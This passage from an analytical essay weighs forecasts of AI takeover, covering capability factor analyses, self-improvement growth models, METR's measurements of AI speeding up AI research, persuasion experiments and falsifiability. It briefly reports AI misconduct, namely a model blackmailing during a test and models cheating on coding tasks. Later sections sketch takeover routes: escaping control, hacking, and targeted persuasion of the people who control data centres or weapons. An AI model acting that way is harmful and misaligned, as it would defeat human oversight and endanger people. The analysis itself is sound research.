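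One well-known experiment suggests that abilities don't always rise together across species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes how Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems and far better than both apes on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. Three species are too few to rule out a factor that appears across dozens, but the experiment shows that a species can be far ahead of another in one domain and about level with it in a different one.

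### Factor analyses of language models

Language models suit this kind of study well because thousands exist and they can all take the same tests. In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). They concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic".

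That conclusion depends partly on how one divides the data. By the formula given earlier, if 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, the first component must account for at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues could therefore have described the same scores as one strong general component with some remaining structure. They also acknowledge that their three-factor model fitted somewhat poorly, as one would expect with so few AI models, although a second statistical method produced a similar division.

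Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

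Ilić and Gignac give several reasons why the factor might be stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired or anxious, so their scores contain less noise. The tests were also long, which reduces noise too, and the average correlation fell to 0.63 among the six shortest. No test measured spatial ability. Three of the tests, covering ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts, correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, which makes them almost the same test. They call their result "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or acquired expertise.

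*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. The paper calls this strong evidence for a general capability, and also a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Both could be true, but benchmarks that are mostly written exams can't show whether a model is good at thinking in general or only at written exams.

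Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It chooses these numbers so that 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) comes as close as possible to each model's actual score on each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This method lets Epoch compare models that have no benchmarks in common. But it assumes that one number per model is enough, so the index's existence is not evidence that it is. A model that does very well on code and badly on images would still get a single score, in between the two.

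### Size and date as common causes

Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have both larger feet and more schooling. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation would nearly disappear. Similarly, later language models are usually larger than earlier ones and have learned from more and better data, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show correlations between almost any two abilities.

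Burnell and colleagues published enough figures to estimate the effect of size. If two abilities correlate at r, and they correlate with size at s and t, then the correlation that remains after allowing for size is

(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)).

Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51 in the data. Comprehension correlates with the logarithm of model size at 0.70, and reasoning at 0.51. After controlling for size, the correlation between comprehension and reasoning falls to about 0.25.

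| Pair of factors | Correlation | After allowing for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

With only 29 models, chance could easily produce correlations as small as those in the last column. Scores on tasks of the same type are still correlated, but most of the correlation between the three types seems to come from model size.

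Their scores also show how abilities can differ between models of the same size. OpenAI's original GPT-3 and its later text-davinci-003 both have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but the later model had extra training in following instructions. On a scale where 0 is the average of the sample, its reasoning score was 3.58, against −0.02 for GPT-3, while its language modelling score was only slightly higher, at 0.47 against 0.13. For the smallest pair of models, with 2.7 billion parameters each, the language modelling score was −4.00 with the extra training and −0.51 without it, while reasoning hardly differed. The models in each pair may also have differed in other ways. Still, this comparison is closer to a test that could separate Thomson's explanation from Spearman's, and the two abilities changed by very different amounts.

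The larger study gives the general factor more support. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the factor and the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29% of the differences in the factor (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Their models were also close in age. The typical one had been in the repository for about five months, and the middle half were uploaded within 99 days of one another. Differences in size and date therefore can't fully explain a strong factor in this sample. Differences in training still could, since two models of equal size may have learned from very different amounts of text, and a better-trained model would tend to do better on all 12 tests.

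*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) broadens the criticism. It argues that factor analyses mistake a model's scale for a capability, and that the same error affects "observational scaling laws", which use the scores of existing models to predict how performance grows with scale. Its statistical model, designed to avoid the error, describes the scores more simply than the factor analyses do and predicts new results better than the scaling laws do.

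For forecasting a takeover, it may be enough that abilities rise together because of a common cause outside the models. If more computing power and data improve nearly every ability, developers who keep adding them will produce models that are better at nearly everything, whether or not a single ability underlies the rest. When Alexander observes that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets, he is comparing generations from GPT-2 to GPT-6. Differences in computing power and data confound this comparison the most, but it is still the one that matters to him because his claim is about later generations.

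A forecaster can't treat the general factor as a second, independent reason to expect broad progress. If the correlations between abilities come from scale, they last only as long as scale keeps improving each ability. Ilić and Gignac saw signs that this can stop. In their sample, the general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and gradually from 30 billion to 80 billion, while the factor for reading and knowledge had almost no relationship with size above 45 billion. Those models are small by current standards, so the thresholds mean little now. But past correlations did not indicate that one group of abilities would level off before the rest.

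### Uneven abilities in the same system

A strong general factor can exist alongside a jagged profile, because correlations don't depend on the level of the scores. If every model's score on a vision test fell by 40 points, no correlation would change. The models that were best at everything else would still be best at vision, but all of them might be worse at it than a child.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses of this kind with *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. In November 2026 the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants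 in a family.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The same five models solved every family when Kelly and colleagues counted success on any of several attempts, so the models are mostly unreliable on these questions rather than completely unable to answer them. Reliability still matters for a takeover. A secret plan with 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, would work only about 54% of the time unless the system could notice its mistakes and recover from them.

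Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and kept only those on which a failure would look absurd. It therefore doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

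AI vision looks even weaker on a harder test. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 questions about what an image or short video implies, such as which way the wind is blowing, judging from a flag. People scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, even though it is of the same generation as the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. However, an answer counted only if it met every point the graders were looking for.

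These low scores are rising, however. On Elorian's test, OpenAI's models improved from 30.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 46.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol), and Anthropic's improved from 30.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 44.6% (Claude Opus 5.5). An ability that lags far behind can still improve from one version to the next, as forecasters who expect broad progress would predict.

Differences between models released at about the same time are less consistent across tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar overall scores on Elorian's test, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher on video and 6 points lower on still images. The margins of error are several points wide, so the gap on images may be due to chance, but the gap on video probably isn't. When models are close in overall strength, their particular strengths matter more, and their ranking on one task is a poorer guide to their ranking on another.

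Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Models were already passing professional exams by then, so anyone who judged them by their exam results would have greatly overestimated what they could do for a client.

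Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Critics who took the 2.5% as a lasting limit were wrong, and so was anyone who assumed that an ability so far behind would take many years to improve. Anthropic also reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, half as much as Fable 5.2. Those two models did equally well on freelance work, although GPT-6 Astra was nine points ahead on Elorian's visual questions. Even the best agent still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

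### From tested models to untested minds

A general factor is useful for ranking members of the population that produced it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average test correlated 0.81 with the general factor, so a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on a typical test. Someone with a new model of the same kind could run a few tests and estimate its rank on the others fairly well, and Burnell and colleagues suggest shortening benchmarks for this reason. But a model's rank doesn't show how well it performs in absolute terms. In October 2025, a ranking might have predicted which agent would come first on the freelance projects, but not that this agent would fail 97.5% of them.

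The ranking becomes unreliable when it is applied to another population. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with an imaginary "football quotient" that combines the skills that matter in football. The score might be a sensible way to compare human players, but it doesn't help answer the post's question of whether GPT-4 or a trained monkey is better at football, because neither combines speed, stamina and ball control the way people do.

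IQ tests have the same limitation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on them, and argue that such puzzle solving goes with a wider set of abilities in one species at best. A high score is a fair sign that a person can also count the mugs in a picture, but not that a language model can, because the link between the two skills depends on how human brains develop. The primate scale can't be applied to humans at all, because it measures how often researchers have reported certain behaviour in a species, adjusted for how much they have studied it, and there is no comparable count for humans.

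Superintelligence would lie outside every population tested so far. The scores in these studies only measure distance from the average of a particular sample, so they have no natural zero or fixed unit. Extending the scale far beyond the best member of that sample assumes that the same abilities would still correlate there, and the studies contain no data on that. Predicting the abilities of the next model requires a much smaller step, because it would be built by similar methods and be only somewhat stronger. The evidence favours that model improving on most of the tested abilities, which makes it more likely that many of them will pass the human level at around the same time.

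Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests also leave out much of what a takeover would require, such as long-term planning, secrecy and managing an industry. Those abilities may well rise with the rest, but researchers would have to measure them across many models, including models of similar size and date, to find out.

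## Whether greater ability keeps growing and turns into power

Past test scores suggest that the next AI models will be better than today's at most tasks, but a takeover would need much more than one better generation of models. Forecasts of takeover usually assume that AI systems good at research will build better systems at an increasing pace, and that a system with enough ability could take control of the world. Either assumption could hold without the other. AI might improve ever faster while people kept it confined, or it might improve slowly and gain control because people handed over one job after another.

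### The mathematics of self-improvement

Bostrom describes recursive self-improvement with two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of further gains, or how much effort one more unit of improvement takes. If I is the system's intelligence, then

dI/dt = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

People supply all the effort at first. As the system takes over more of the work, optimisation power rises with I. Recalcitrance may change too. It falls if each discovery makes the next one easier, and rises if researchers make the easy discoveries first. Suppose that optimisation power is proportional to Iᵃ and recalcitrance to Iᵇ. Writing p for a − b, the relation becomes

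dI/dt = c·Iᵖ,

where c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The table shows what happens if I starts at 1 and c is 1 a year.

| p | I after t years | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a hundredfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 9 years | 99 years | 999 years |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 years | 18 years | 61 years |
| 1 | eᵗ | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
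| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 years | 0.99 years | 0.999 years |

With p = 0.5, growth is quadratic. Better systems still speed up the work, but each tenfold gain takes longer than the last. With p = 1, growth is exponential and every tenfold gain takes the same 2.3 years. With p = 2, I becomes infinite after exactly one year. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must become inaccurate before then, though perhaps only after an enormous gain.

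Bostrom gets p = 2 by assuming that optimisation power rises in proportion to I while recalcitrance falls as 1/I. In his example, people working alone would double the system's ability every 18 months. Counting from when the system contributes as much effort as they do, its ability doubles by 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, according to Thorstad, who calls this a very strong assumption about growth.

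In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He draws attention to the generation time, which is how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Suppose that each generation of AI takes a month to build, and that the first multiplies ability by 2, the next by 4, the next by 8 and so on. After a year, ability has grown by a factor of 2⁷⁸. This is faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date. To reach infinity within a year, the generation times would have to shrink towards zero, for example from six months to three to one and a half. That can't happen as long as developers need weeks to train a large model. But a takeover wouldn't require infinite ability, since AI could surpass people with much slower growth.

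### Diminishing returns

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that self-improvement would then quickly make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Rapid growth often stops, and he gives world population as an example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

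Thorstad's main reason to expect AI progress to slow down is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their hardware every two years between 1971 and 2014, but they had to spend far more to do it because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the cause lies in the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

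The chip figures show that ideas can become harder to find without p falling below 1. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times, for a gain of roughly three millionfold. Productivity fell only eighteenfold, or roughly with the 0.2 power of capacity, since 3,000,000 to the power 0.2 is about 20. If research effort had risen automatically with anything more than the 0.2 power of capacity, growth would have been faster than exponential. Research effort did not rise automatically, because companies had to hire the extra researchers. AI differs from chips because better AI can itself do more research. Thorstad's evidence is therefore a reason to expect a lower p, but it leaves open whether p is above or below 1.

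In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describe the same threshold as the point where returns to software research equal one. Returns are greater than one if doubling the total research effort to date would more than double the quality of AI software. In that case, the loop can speed up even if nobody builds more chips.

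Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

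The chess result depends on the unit. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress gives p = 0 if I is measured in rating points and p = 1 if it is measured in odds, so p has no definite value without a unit for I. For self-improvement, a sensible unit is the amount of research a system can do, measured for example by the number of human researchers it could replace.

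Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that if recalcitrance rises in step with optimisation power, their ratio settles to a constant and growth becomes linear. To judge whether this is likely, he looks at prediction, which he considers part of every kind of intelligence. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its accuracy can't exceed perfection, and its hardware limits its speed. Starting assumptions are by definition not learned from data, so the system has no intelligent way to improve them alone, and getting more data requires contact with the world.

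This is a good argument against the idea that a mind could become vastly powerful just by rewriting its own code on a fixed machine. It applies less well to AI companies, which keep adding chips and data and have repeatedly found network designs that learn more from the same examples. The existence of a limit also doesn't show that it is close, and the known physical limits on computing are far above the brain's capacity. Benthall says his argument is not decisive.

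### Chollet and Yudkowsky on feedback loops

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Mind Matters (2018) quotes one of his premises, that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. He attributes such achievements to civilisation, working over many generations with the help of books, computers and institutions, and therefore expects an AI to be one more contributor to this slow collective process.

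Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in a 2017 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He points out that a single system can outdo all of civilisation at some tasks. After playing against itself for three days, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Adding more people to a problem is also inefficient. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

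Go is an easy case for Yudkowsky's argument because a program can generate all the experience it needs from the rules, whereas AI researchers have to train models and see how they turn out. But Chollet's premise is about lone minds, and AI companies can run thousands of copies of a model that share files and divide the work, much as people in a civilisation do.

Chollet's stronger argument is that feedback loops are already common and don't cause explosive growth. Scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments, and empires use conquered land to raise larger armies. In each case, Chollet says, other parts of the system become bottlenecks and rivals push back, so progress stays linear or levels off. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people worked on it.

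Yudkowsky replies that the world economy contains the same loops and has grown exponentially, because people find ways around bottlenecks. He mostly agrees with Chollet about recent science but blames bureaucracy. The economy is a good counterexample to the claim that such systems can only grow linearly. But at 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so the economy gives little support to the idea of a sudden explosion. Exponential growth is alarming only if the doubling time is short, which depends on c as much as on p.

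Yudkowsky also guesses at the effect of bottlenecks. He imagines that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50 if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had no new experiments in physics or biology. Nobody had data to test such a guess in 2017, but by 2026 developers were measuring how much AI contributed to their own research.

### Progress measurements from 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks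 with checkable answers.

The doubling time has become shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days. If I is the time horizon, a constant doubling time means p = 1 and a shrinking one suggests a higher p. Between 2025 and late 2026, the growth rate rose by about 23% while the horizon grew 27-fold. Since 27 to the power 0.06 is about 1.22, the simplest estimate of p is about 1.06.

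That estimate assumes that c stayed the same, but it didn't. Developers spent much more on chips during those years, which would have sped up progress even if no AI had helped with the research. The shorter doubling time could therefore come from a strong feedback loop, a larger budget or both, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell which.

Human working time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI here too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. This changed doubling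 times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the claim that a model can do 27 hours of work.

Progress is also weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI research needs both working code and good judgement about which experiments to run, so a value of p estimated from checkable tasks may be too high for research as a whole.

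More direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated how fast its models were improving on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

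If METR is right, AI is now speeding up the development of AI, which nobody could show in 2017. What this implies for p depends on what one point on the index means. If a point is a fixed amount of ability, the rate can double with any p above zero. With p = 0.5, it doubles whenever I quadruples. If a point is a fixed percentage gain, feedback alone can double the rate only if p is above 1. Even then, one speed-up does not show that another will follow, because AI assistants might double the pace of research once and then speed it up no further.

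Forecasters have drawn different conclusions from the assessment. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in it, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In March, months before the assessment, Lambert (2026) accepted in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but denied that it leads to a fast takeoff.

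Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He considers the evidence for the first stage much stronger than he had expected. The second stage could still weaken, because experiments need chips as well as labour. If twice the labour yields only 1.5 times the effort, the other stages have to make up the difference or the loop slows down. Davidson thinks the recent speed-up shows that a shortage of chips does not yet prevent extra labour from making much difference, though it could later. He thinks an intelligence explosion could "still go either way".

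On the first stage, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at research tasks that were given to the company's agents and would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these without help in October, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

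Thorstad's point about bottlenecks lets us estimate how much such percentages could speed up the work. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 23% gives a speed-up of at most 1.3 times, and 46% gives at most 1.85. These limits are generous, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and keep others for themselves. But a share of 90% allows a tenfold speed-up and 99% allows a hundredfold one, so steady progress in automation could have modest effects for years and then very large ones.

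AI labour is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips, which could weaken the second of Davidson's stages.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026) combines these pieces in a model, and an explosion happened in 49% of its simulations. The model assumes that software alone drives the explosion, with fixed numbers of chips and people. AI must both take over a growing share of research tasks and do each task with less and less computing, and neither can substitute for the other. Recent data suggest that AI's share of the tasks is growing fast enough, while gains in efficiency are close to the borderline. The result depends most on the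 rate of efficiency gains, which is poorly known, so the 49% mostly reflects missing data. These measurements don't justify confidence that p is above 1 or that it is below 1.

### From a lead in ability to a lead in power

The second assumption is that greater ability turns into control. Bostrom connects the two through a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. How large a lead becomes depends partly on p, and a small lead becomes overwhelming by itself only if growth is explosive. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both follow the same curve. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's system is always about 1.8 times as able as the rival's. If p = 2 and ability would become infinite after 12 months, the leader's system is 4 times as able after 11 months and 31 times as able three days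 before the 12 months are up. If p is below 1, the leader's relative advantage shrinks.

Thorstad similarly concludes that without an intelligence explosion, rivals would have time to catch up and governments would have time to react. He argues that anyone who still expects a catastrophe must explain how more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and social influence, would add up to one. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of ending humanity. This comparison counts more against claims of extinction than against claims of takeover, because small groups have seized whole countries without killing most of the inhabitants.

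Chollet doubts that intelligence brings much power. He argues that if it did, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are much alike. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or a million times faster, so his career shows little about what such a brain could do.

Yudkowsky is right that small differences in ability between people are a poor guide to the effects of larger gaps. This answers an objection, but it doesn't show that a larger gap would give an AI control. Among people, power depends heavily on office, wealth and allies. An AI would have to acquire these or do without them, and the difficulty depends on which it tries.

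### Progress that needs experiments

Some ways of gaining power depend on new technology, and an AI might have to run experiments before it could build any. Pinker made this point about clinical trials in his exchange with Aaronson. Suppose, for example, that an existing drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need almost 400 patients in each group. If the drug takes a year to work, the trial will take at least a year. A cleverer researcher could choose better drugs to test and might need fewer patients, but would still have to run the trial to learn the result.

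Yudkowsky objects that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. He is right about the logic, and how much AI needs varies by field. Mathematics needs none, because a system can try an idea, learn at once whether it is sound and try again, all inside a data centre. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, each with a version that a computer can check. That problem, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question about which problems computers can solve quickly.

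Progress is slower in biology, where laboratories have to make and test each design. OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, describes how its general-purpose models designed new proteins, which laboratories then made and tested against five targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (2026), in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, reports OpenAI's figure for the success rate. That rate is low compared with mathematics, where a proof checker can reject every bad attempt within moments, but it is useful in biology because a random protein would almost never work.

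At that 11% success rate, a laboratory that tests 40 designs has a 99% chance of finding at least one that binds, if the designs succeed or fail independently (1 − 0.89⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99). Finding one therefore still requires experiments, but only a few dozen. A useful drug must then work in cells, in animals and in people, and better thinking can reduce the time each of those stages takes but not eliminate it.

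Progress in much of technology does require experiments, but this protects people more against some kinds of takeover than others. An AI that needed new weapons or factories would have to obtain equipment and materials and run many rounds of tests, which would slow it down and give people chances to notice. An AI that relied on breaking into computers could practise on copies of the software it meant to attack. Persuasion falls between these cases because it requires contact with people, but AI systems already talk to more than a billion of them.

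### How far persuasion goes

AI is already better than expert humans at some kinds of persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that AI changed what people did as well as what they told researchers.

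A takeover would probably require persuading people without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study of 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

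The comparison is evidence against the idea that an AI could quietly change what a population thinks through everyday chats. The small effect still matters, since moving every voter by a point could decide a close election. But the large effect came from conversations in which the AI was openly trying to persuade people, so they could argue back, end the conversation or ask another AI for the opposing case. Both experiments also tested far smaller requests than a takeover would involve. Someone who gives to charity or changes their mind about a tax may still refuse to hand over a password, and many organisations require several people to approve important decisions.

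An AI might not need to persuade a whole population. It could look for the few people who control a data centre or a weapons system, learn about each of them and make thousands of attempts to persuade them. Neither experiment measured how well this would work. An average effect across thousands of participants is weak evidence of how far the most susceptible one in a thousand would go, and a system that could wait and choose its targets would focus mostly on those people.

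### The pace of people and organisations

Even if AI can do the work, people have to decide to use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and METR's tests suggest a similar gap.

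In a September 2026 note, Narayanan sets out distinctions that people tend to overlook: delegating a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, automating tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process, and automating a process doesn't always speed up progress. His main example is software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet he finds that they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise.

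METR's estimate, published two months later, is a partial answer to this. Anthropic's models do seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, so automation has sped up at least one measurable kind of progress at one company. A human bottleneck could still prevent anything faster than that doubling. The speedup also happened at a company whose staff build AI and want to use it, whereas hospitals, courts and power companies have more to lose from a mistake and less reason to hurry.

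In Williams's terms, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mostly agree with the boldest forecasters about the direction of change, but not about its speed and scale. That disagreement is bigger than it may sound, because in the growth model, lowering p from 1 to 0.5 leaves the direction of progress unchanged but lengthens the time needed for a thousandfold gain from 7 years to 61. The evidence that AI keeps getting better is now overwhelming, but it can't by itself support a predicted date.

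Slow-moving organisations offer weaker protection against a takeover than against other kinds of disruption. An AI that escaped human control would not have to wait for a hospital's approval, although it would still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Companies can also remove the human bottleneck. Narayanan wants them to keep it, because people need regular contact with the work to stay in charge. He warns that this arrangement could fail if AI systems built their successors in a fully closed loop, and he thinks regulating that loop would be better than limiting computing power. A company that believes its rivals are about to close the loop has a strong incentive to do so before them.

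## Whether predictions of takeover can be tested

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving, but no one can observe a takeover before it happens, so some critics conclude that predictions of takeover are unscientific. Whether they are right depends on what else the predictions imply that researchers could check beforehand.

### What falsifiability requires

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. A single black swan would refute "All swans are white", but no observation would refute "There is a purple swan somewhere", because nobody can search everywhere. The claim that AI will take over someday is also unfalsifiable unless it includes a deadline. Someone who predicts a takeover by 2035 will be wrong if people are still in control in 2036.

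The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also meets Popper's standard, since it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people survived. But the result would come too late to guide anyone, and nobody would be alive to confirm the title if it were true. Probabilities are even harder to refute, because a forecaster who puts the risk at 80% also gives survival a 20% chance.

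The more serious objection is that the theory behind such forecasts predicts nothing that anyone can check beforehand. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise it against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They agree that demanding evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they think a theory should be supported by existing evidence and make predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because, they argue, it makes no such predictions.

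Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that training doesn't give an AI the goals its developers intend. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of misbehaviour that they think fit the theory, including blackmail by an Anthropic model during a test, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They regard friendly behaviour as weak evidence against it, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way.

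Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

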